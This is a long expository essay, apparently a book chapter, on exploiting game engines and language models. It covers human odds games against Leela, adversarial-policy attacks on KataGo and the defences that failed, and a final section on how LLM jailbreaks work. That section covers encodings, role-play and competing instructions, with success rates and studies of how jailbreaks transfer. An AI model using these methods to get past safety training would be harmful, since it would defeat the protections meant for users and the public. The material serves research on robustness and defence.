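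Joel Benjamin, who had helped train Deep Blue, was the only player in the table to win a match at knight odds against an odds network. He had an hour per game, while the bot moved in about a second. Kaufman reported in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the developers raised the bot's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Kaufman accepted that the improvement could be a coincidence.

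Hikaru Nakamura, who had beaten Rybka in 2008 by locking the board, won his first game against Leela at knight odds and then lost 13 of the next 15. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, still considered this much better than usual. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. Kaufman thought that a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make the match about even for Nakamura.

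Fast games make the bot look stronger than it is. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little because people make silly oversights in it. Kaufman replied that few titled players will play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games.

An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 partly answered the objection. Players rated about 2166 on average had 90 minutes per game and an extra rook, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela, playing at blitz speed, won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts Leela's performance rating at 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters. The extra time clearly helped the humans, but by Lichess's measure, which uses Stockfish to judge each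 move, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, had a losing record on his first day but finished with 20 points to 14. The bot had no network trained for these odds, so it used one trained for rook odds (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). The bot's results suggest that training for one handicap also helps with a related one.

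The next challenge began on 21 March 2026. Leela played without its two knights, and each side had three minutes. The prize would go to the first player with an overall winning score and at least ten wins. Kaufman thought that winning it would probably take a player of Xiong's class.

### The bot closes the board

Players once beat engines by closing the position and waiting. When Leela gives odds, it closes the position and the human tries to open it. The human also wants to trade pieces, because an extra piece counts for more when fewer are left, but Leela usually avoids trades. During his knight-odds match, Nakamura complained that he could neither keep the position open nor trade pieces.

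Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that avoiding exchanges helps a player who is behind in material against any opponent, human or engine, because it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. Sadler shows that Leela still makes some trades, exchanging its opponent's active pieces so that its advancing pawns can hem in the others.

Closing the board is a bigger change, since Kaufman thought it had hurt Rybka against Milov in 2008. Leela can do it because it plays locked positions far better than earlier engines did, and because locked pawns limit what the human's extra piece can do. In the queen-for-knight games, players often could not see how to make progress without giving material back. Those who beat the bot needed more than 70 moves on average.

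A weaker player can still draw by locking the board. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, played 14 games against Leela at rook odds and the same 3+2 pace as Nakamura, drawing five and losing nine. In two of the draws, one of which lasted 125 moves, he blocked the pawns and moved his king back and forth between g1 and h1 while Leela manoeuvred without breaking through. But he had started with an extra rook, so a draw was a good result for Leela.

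### Nearly a thousand attempts

Lichess member ArnieChipmunk, a Candidate Master, needed about 150 attempts to beat the bot LeelaKnightOdds with White, as he describes in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. Winning with Black took much longer, and he began resigning within a few moves unless the bot played one of three openings he wanted.

One of these was the Center Game, on which he had written a book. In one line he could give back his extra knight for a pawn and reach an endgame he believed was winning. He lost it several times, but the bot kept following the same plan, which was not the best defence according to Stockfish. He corrected his play a little each time until he won. By then he had played almost 1,000 games against the bot and scored barely 1%.

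He later beat the version without the b1 knight, again after several attempts, by using the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation, and a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy had devised for it. ArnieChipmunk's *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* explains that he chose this line because LeelaKnightOdds plays ordinary openings despite its missing knight, which works well in closed positions but is risky in sharp lines that open quickly. The old advice for beating computers, to keep the position closed, would have led him into the positions where this bot was strongest.

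When it launched, LeelaKnightOdds had some randomness in its first six moves, much as Shannon had suggested. But this only makes a player wait longer for the right opening, and resigning an unwanted game costs almost nothing. If a player has a 1 in 200 chance of winning each game, the chance of at least one win in 500 games is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

even if he learns nothing along the way. ArnieChipmunk did learn, and his opponent did not.

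Xiong's 20–14 score is much better evidence of playing strength, though he also credited his many one-minute practice games against the queen-odds bot. But the overall score hardly matters to someone who needs to succeed only once. The developers occasionally replace networks and adjust the search, which can spoil a line that a player has worked out, but between updates the player can keep practising against the same opponent.

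## 2022 to 2026: attacks on superhuman Go programs and the failed defences

ArnieChipmunk found his winning lines by playing the same bot almost 1,000 times. In Go, researchers automated this kind of practice by having a program play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, until the program won nearly every time.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones do not move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Under the rules in these experiments, a player's score is the number of points their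 stones occupy or surround.

### The cyclic attack

The attack targets a group of stones connected in a ring. The attacker first places a few stones that look hopeless, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding them. The attacker then gradually encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save it, for instance by capturing the stones inside, but it evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until no escape is left.

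The capture can reverse a lopsided game. Suppose KataGo leads by 210 points to 150, and the ring contains 40 stones. When the attacker captures the ring, 40 points move from KataGo to the attacker, who then leads by 190 to 170.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) analysed a typical game in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. Its opponent started placing the inner stones on move 20, began surrounding KataGo's ring around them on move 74, and closed the ring's last way out on move 189. Until then, someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring. In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for much of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

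### How the researchers trained the attacker

The attacker was an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent. Its opponent, KataGo, learned Go by self-play, as AlphaZero learned chess, and picks its moves with a similar search. Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the June 2022 version they attacked played like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, meaning the search passed through the current position 512 times, it was more than 600 rating points above the best human.

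The researchers allowed themselves "grey-box" access, meaning they could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not look at the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

The adversary started with random network weights and trained on games against KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to estimate which replies were likely, so it planned against KataGo specifically rather than the best possible defence. Leela's search-contempt uses a similar idea. An adversary that always loses learns slowly, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search, eventually up to 131,072 visits.

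The first attack was almost a trick with the rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, although the scattered stones kept that area from counting as its territory under the computer rules, and the adversary passed too and won. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points just before losing by 86. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. But when KataGo searched with just eight visits per move, it lost 15% of games.

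The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But another adversary learned to exploit the rule by setting up positions where whichever side plays first in a shared area loses its stones there. The right move in such positions is to pass, which the rule forbade. Chess programmers had run a similar risk when they patched individual habits of their engines.

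Training against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack and took about 2,200 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, raised the estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%.

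Against KataGo without the patch, the adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97% when it used 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where one move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 60% and 84%. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

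### Amateurs beat the attacker, and a human copies it

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to ordinary amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it with both colours. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. Because it plays so badly otherwise, its wins over KataGo are much stronger evidence of a specific flaw than wins by a good all-round player would be.

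The attack also worked, though much less often, on engines the adversary had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player who loses to novices, as the adversary does, would normally never beat either one. The adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicted the opponent's next move.

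People could carry out the attack more flexibly than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a KataGo bot that the team had not set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Both KataGo and Leela Zero lost to him at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the ring against more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

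Nakamura's win over Rybka is the nearest chess parallel, but a chess player who blunders before the board is locked usually loses at once. The Go attacker can concede most of the board first, because capturing the ring is worth more than everything the attacker gives up, and KataGo helps to build the ring.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, discusses the problem in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players use a rule of thumb to tell a real eye from a false one, which the opponent can eventually force them to fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because losing those points usually cuts the surrounding stones apart. In a ring, the stones can still be connected the long way round, so an eye that looks false may be real.

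In this example a living ring looks dead, whereas the cyclic attack works because the program mistakes a dead ring for a living one. Both show how a rule that fits ordinary groups can fail on rings. Wu thinks KataGo's network learned such rules from ordinary groups and applied them to rings, which were too rare in self-play to correct the mistake. Nobody is sure of the exact mechanism.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that the ring itself matters. They took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break it, without changing which groups were alive or what the best moves were, and KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The two versions produced similar network activity up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed across the whole board. Later training on rings changed the same channels.

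The flaw therefore combines two of the causes that also affect chess engines, a wrong rule and too few examples to expose it. More search might still have compensated for the wrong rule, because a search that reaches the capture shows that the ring was not safe. But the search has to try the right moves to reach the capture, and the same network guides which moves it tries.

An example with invented numbers shows how expensive this can be. If every move in a position looks equally good, a search like AlphaZero's divides its visits in proportion to the probabilities that the network gives each move. Suppose the capture needs three attacking moves and the network, which sees no danger, gives each a probability of 1%. Even if KataGo's own replies are certain, only one visit in

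1 / 0.01³ = 1,000,000

will follow the whole sequence. If the capture needs five such moves, the figure is one in ten billion. Once a visit finds the capture, the search returns to it more often, but it has to find it first.

With half a million visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of ten positions it had misplayed with 1,600. But the adversary from those games had trained only against fairly shallow search. The fully trained adversary set its traps earlier. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

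Deeper search removed most horizon errors in chess because human opponents could not keep setting traps beyond the new depth. The adversary in Go kept finding attacks that worked against deeper search because it continued to train while KataGo searched more. This is closer to AlphaZero's results on the Penrose chess positions, where extra search hardly helped.

### Training on hand-made positions

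Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022, after an early version of the research appeared. He spent several hours choosing positions from the adversary's games and adding variations, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring.

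This small change stopped the original adversary. By May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the new networks, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test as KataGo's training continued. Another retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to the training in February 2024. By May, another version, which builds a larger, elongated ring, was winning 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. According to the paper's introduction, the retrained attack succeeded 92% of the time, up from 0% for the original, and used 8% as much computing as the defence.

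The researchers also found a "gift" attack, which does not need a ring. KataGo needlessly offers two stones for capture, as if it could then capture one in return. Most Go rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, a ban known as superko. The adversary arranges the stones so that superko blocks KataGo's recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

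KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The rule probably changes the result so rarely that training gave the network little reward for taking it into account. The gift attack took 6% as much compute as KataGo's training and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It became much less effective as KataGo searched more, because the trap is only a few moves deep and search can find it.

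### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Eight games in 10,000 may have been too few. In the second defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary and the rest were self-play. The defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo.

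Each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it still beat earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, whose ring enclosed an unusually small group, won 59% of games against the ninth KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To a human, the variations from round to round are subtle and equally easy to answer, but what the network learned about one ring did not transfer smoothly to the next.

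A real attacker would not take part in the nine rounds, so the researchers also trained a new adversary against only the finished program. They started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. The new adversary also learned to make a ring, but a long one surrounded by stones that KataGo could capture on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, although its training took less than 5% of the defender's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training hardly helped.

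The defence also weakened KataGo in normal play. With equal search, the June 2022 version won 66% of its games against the hardened one, which implies a loss of about 115 rating points. Stockfish's developers would reject a change that lost even a tiny fraction of that. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so more rounds would take a lot of computing unless someone finds a faster way to produce attacks.

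### Replacing the network

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might misjudge a large ring of stones because it has to piece the ring together from local information. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a shared design seemed a likelier cause than a separate flaw in each program.

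The team tested this idea by training a Go engine with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer can relate distant points of the board within one layer. The engine learned from its own games, so it could not have inherited the flaw from another program. With 32,768 visits per move, it played about as well as the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

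Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The result is weaker evidence that attacks need little compute. The engine had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary's total training took more than four times as many, although the retraining alone took fewer than the engine's training.

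*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in 24 games from the original research that contained rings. Those games test the network against old attacks, and KataGo's own defence had also done well against old attacks until someone retrained the adversary.

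The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues, including those they repeat from the earlier paper. The last column compares the attack's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it was built on, with the defender's.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
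| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
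| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer engine | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did help. Against the 2022 KataGo, the attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits, while no attack on a later KataGo won as often, even at only 65,536 visits. But each win rate measures only the best attack so far, and the rates did not fall steadily. The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 one, despite five more months of training on rings, because it faced a better attack.

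### Three ways to measure robustness

Tseng and colleagues proposed three standards that do not depend on one particular attack. One is human-robustness, which means that a program has no game-losing weakness that a person would avoid. In the hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. All the defended versions of KataGo fail, since an amateur can answer a ring attack almost every time by capturing the stones inside.

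Training-compute robustness measures how expensive a successful attack is. For a program π and a chosen success rate 1 − p, it is

min C(a), over all attackers a that beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

where C(a) is the compute needed to train the attacker, which may use no more compute per move than π does. Dividing by the cost of training π gives a relative figure. Nobody can try every possible attacker, so an experiment can only give an upper limit. The new adversary that won 81% of games for 5% of the compute shows that the hardened KataGo's relative robustness at that success rate, with 512 visits, is at most 5%. A cheaper attack could lower this figure, but no experiment can raise it.

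The researchers were less sure of their last measure, inference-compute robustness, which is how fast a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. They compared this with how fast its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By this standard, the defended programs did fairly well against the gift attack and the new adversary that stalled at 4,096 visits, but poorly against the strongest ring attacks.

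The measures can conflict. An attack that wins 4% of the time poses little risk to someone who runs KataGo with 4,096 visits, even though it exposes a mistake that no amateur would make. The risk is greater for someone who runs KataGo on a phone with 512 visits.

### Self-play as the suspected cause

With convolution ruled out as the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. When a program only plays an equally strong opponent with the same tendencies, training gives it little incentive to explore strange positions. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither will build one to exploit the other, and the error can persist through millions of games. AlphaZero's neglect of fortresses in chess has a similar explanation.

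The evidence that self-play causes the flaw is indirect. The transformer engine was also trained by self-play, so the experiment could not separate the effect of self-play from a more general problem with neural networks. A fair test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it. Other researchers have used such populations in the video game StarCraft II, and a different alternative to ordinary self-play has worked in the board game Stratego. Nobody has yet shown that either approach produces a Go engine without the flaw.

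Ordinary self-play does not always leave errors this easy to exploit. Leela also learned by self-play, yet humans cannot reliably beat it from the normal starting position. A similar automated attack on a top chess engine might find a flaw that human opponents have missed, but the flaw would have to let the attacker win, not just draw.

Tseng and colleagues still saw two possible ways to defend Go programs. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the important variations. They also suggested defences that change while an attacker is learning. In all these experiments KataGo stayed frozen while the adversary played many games against it, and an opponent that updated itself during those games would be harder to exploit.

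### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu has continued to add rings to KataGo's training. In the Go Magic interview, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, number of liberties and kind of eye, and several groups may be racing to capture one another. Five such features with four possible values each would give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Wu thinks people can grasp the idea from a few examples, but that a network needs examples of most combinations and will still fail on some.

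KataGo's public training run was still going in May 2026, when version 1.16.5 came out with mostly bug fixes. That summer the project released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play much better at nearly the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of newly trained ring attacks on these networks. The earlier transformer engine's failure is a reason for caution, but that engine was much weaker and had never trained on rings.

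In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received two extra stones and more time because humans can no longer compete with top engines on even terms. He lost the first game but won the match 2–1, taking the last game by 11½ points (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

In his second game, Shin played much as chess players who receive odds are advised to play. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), his two handicap stones were worth a lead of about 17 points. He chose a long standard opening sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and generally avoided fights. He won by 4½ points after 299 moves. The time limits also favoured him, since he had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo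 had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Pelrine had used the ring to beat an earlier KataGo bot even after giving it nine stones.

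## 2022 to 2026: jailbreaks as requests that safety training did not cover

KataGo misjudged rings partly because self-play produced so few of them, and jailbreaks are usually explained in a similar way. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests in the forms its developers thought of, but the model may answer the same request in another form. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls this a "failure of invariance", because the model's response changes with the wording even though the user wants the same harmful thing.

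Users had been sharing jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced them to two weaknesses in training, which they named mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. They tried about 30 jailbreaks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

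### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model can learn to read and answer requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse the harmful ones. This is called mismatched generalisation. The request might use a disguised spelling or a rare language, or ask for the answer in an odd layout.

This kind of jailbreak works only if the model understands the form of the request. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests with a text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. By contrast, the most effective role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. A more capable model may resist old jailbreaks better but still be vulnerable to new ones that its predecessor could not understand.

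Putting a request in an unusual form resembles taking an engine out of its opening book. Leaving the book helped a human only if the engine played the resulting position badly, and an unusual form helps a user only if the model can read the request but does not refuse it. The comparison is imperfect because an engine outside its book still looks for good moves, while a model outside its safety training falls back on pretraining, which taught it to continue text, harmful or not.

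Developers can extend safety training to a form of request it missed, much as chess programmers add lines to an opening book. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play jailbreak failed against it. The model also refused a harmless request in that form. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other methods still worked.

### Competing objectives

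Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict, but a user can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions on how to answer that leave little room for a refusal. The model must then disregard either those instructions or its safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of such instructions mattered. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests with one instruction and 6% with a neutrally worded version of it. With another instruction, it answered 25% of the requests, and none when the researchers reversed the instruction's rules.

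The closest parallel in chess is offering an engine material. David Bronstein's pawn offers worked because engines undervalued the attack he got in return. Taking a free pawn is usually right, and so is following a harmless instruction. In both cases the opponent or user offers something that the system's programming or training rewards, and the system gives too little weight to what it loses by accepting. This can work even when the position or the language is familiar.

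A simplified version of the training mathematics shows how the two causes differ. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, then for a given request

odds of answering after training = odds before training ÷ e^(R/β)

where R is the extra reward for refusing and β is the strength of the penalty.

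Suppose the earlier model would answer a harmful request nine times out of ten, which is odds of 9 to 1, and safety training divides those odds by e^(R/β) = 1,000. The trained model's odds are then 0.009 to 1, so it answers about 0.9% of the time. If the user adds an instruction that would have made a refusal a thousand times rarer in the earlier model, that model's odds rise to 9,000 to 1. The trained model's odds rise to 9 to 1, and it answers 90% of the time. This is a case of competing objectives, because safety training still divided the odds by 1,000 but the instruction offset the reduction.

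With mismatched generalisation, the odds of answering before training stay at 9 to 1, but what the model learned about refusing carries over only weakly to the new form. If the divisor falls from 1,000 to 3, the odds become 3 to 1, so the model answers 75% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training never balances reward and penalty perfectly.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, with a penalty of this kind. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models trained in the same way would have the same conflict. Developers can reward refusals more, but safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). Chess programmers faced a similar trade-off when they penalised blocked pawns, because an engine that always avoids closed positions also avoids the good ones.

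Many jailbreaks use both weaknesses. The most effective fixed method in Wei and colleagues' test combined several simpler ones and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, also tested combinations, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, while the best combinations succeeded in five. They argue that reinforcement learning makes harmful answers less likely without removing the ability to give them, and that safety training does not generalise as widely as the model's abilities. But each added technique also gave the model more instructions to follow, so competing objectives could explain the result equally well.

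### Why refusals might spread less than abilities

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said that the reasons safeguards fail were not understood well enough.

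Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than the ability to do the task. Too little safety training may therefore not be the only cause of mismatched generalisation. For example, a drone might have to fly to either of two points a metre apart, on the far side of a no-fly zone. The direct routes are almost identical, but the safe routes may pass the zone on opposite sides. A small change in the task can require a large change in safe behaviour, which makes safe behaviour harder to learn from examples.

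The Lipschitz constant of a rule f, which assigns a behaviour to each task, measures this sensitivity:

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖ over all pairs of different tasks a and b

For a simple class of control problems, Slutzky and colleagues proved that the constant for safe behaviour is at least a certain multiple of the constant for ordinary behaviour. The multiple can be enormous, but it is sometimes below one, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In their experiments, however, the estimated constant was consistently larger with safety requirements.

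They also trained a small language model to copy GPT-5.2 as it handled customer records. One version copied GPT-5.2 under safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and another copied it without them. On the tasks used in training, the two versions had similar copying errors, 16.5 with the rules and 15.8 without. On new tasks the errors rose to 25.9 with the rules and 16.9 without, so the ordinary behaviour carried over almost completely and the safe behaviour much less. This supports mismatched generalisation, although a copying error is not necessarily a harmful act and none of the tasks involved a jailbreak.

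Safety training can even make a model less safe in cases the training does not cover. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests in three kinds of unfinished text left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper attributes this to both causes, saying that the model had learned surface patterns instead of the general idea, and that stopping to refuse conflicted with its pretraining, which favours a coherent continuation.

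### Models with the same training

If jailbreaks work only because safety training missed something, two models with the same training should fail on the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using a public collection of small language models. The collection had three models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, and the three differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers ran the same safety training on two copies of each of these 75 models, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

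They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often the model failed to refuse, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts jailbroke both models to the same relative degree. The researchers corrected the correlations for the noise from using only 20 responses.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
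|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither run nor data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

"Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. The last column shows how often a jailbreak method that beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model does worse than that other method on the second.

The square of the correlation between two models' results is the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's predict. This share is about 61% for models with different pretraining data and separate runs, 66% for models that share only the data, and 97% for models that share the run. Most of the pattern is therefore common to all the models, but about a third depends on the particular pretraining run, and the choice of data makes little difference.

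The accidental part seems to arise over the whole run. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting numbers and data order, so the runs could differ only in hardware, software and tiny, unpredictable variations in calculation. The resulting models correlated at 0.844, which is much closer to the correlation between models from separate runs than between models that share a run.

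The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from a separate run on the same data about 93% as often, so an attacker could expect most strong jailbreaks to carry over. But the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety examples. A developer who fixes the worst weakness found in one model may therefore miss the worst weakness of its successor, even if the training recipe has not changed.

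All 150 models had the same gaps in safety training, so those gaps can explain the shared part of the pattern but cannot fully explain the differences between runs. Perhaps each run generalizes differently to cases the training examples leave open, but the experiment did not test this.

The models' safety training included jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Some of the test prompts came from the same collection, after the researchers had removed those with overlapping wording. On average the models still failed to refuse about 28% of the time, a rate corrected from 53% because the automatic judge had missed many refusals. The researchers themselves labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models and again found that models from the same run agreed more closely.

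The largest of these models had only a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model. But *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that small differences in pretraining matter. It compared branches of a single run that differed only in about the last 1% of their training. Chang and colleagues report that the branches refused requests similarly after their first round of safety training but differently after identical further training.

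### What models from different developers share

The ring attack on KataGo sometimes worked on other Go programs, and jailbreaks also carry over between language models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families. They measured how similar two models were by giving both 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether the models' internal activity grouped the same prompts together. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

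Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity was the cause by training some models to imitate others' answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks then carried over better, although the imitating models had never seen the others' responses to harmful requests. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not only safety training that fails to generalise.

The experiment is good evidence that jailbreaks depend on more than the examples used in safety training, but it does not rule out mismatched generalisation. Two models that represent text similarly may also generalise from their safety training in similar ways, and so fail on the same unfamiliar requests.

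Models that give similar answers also tend to have similar overall failure rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers to the same questions. About 50 questions, instead of 2,622, were enough to identify the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Harmless questions predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones.

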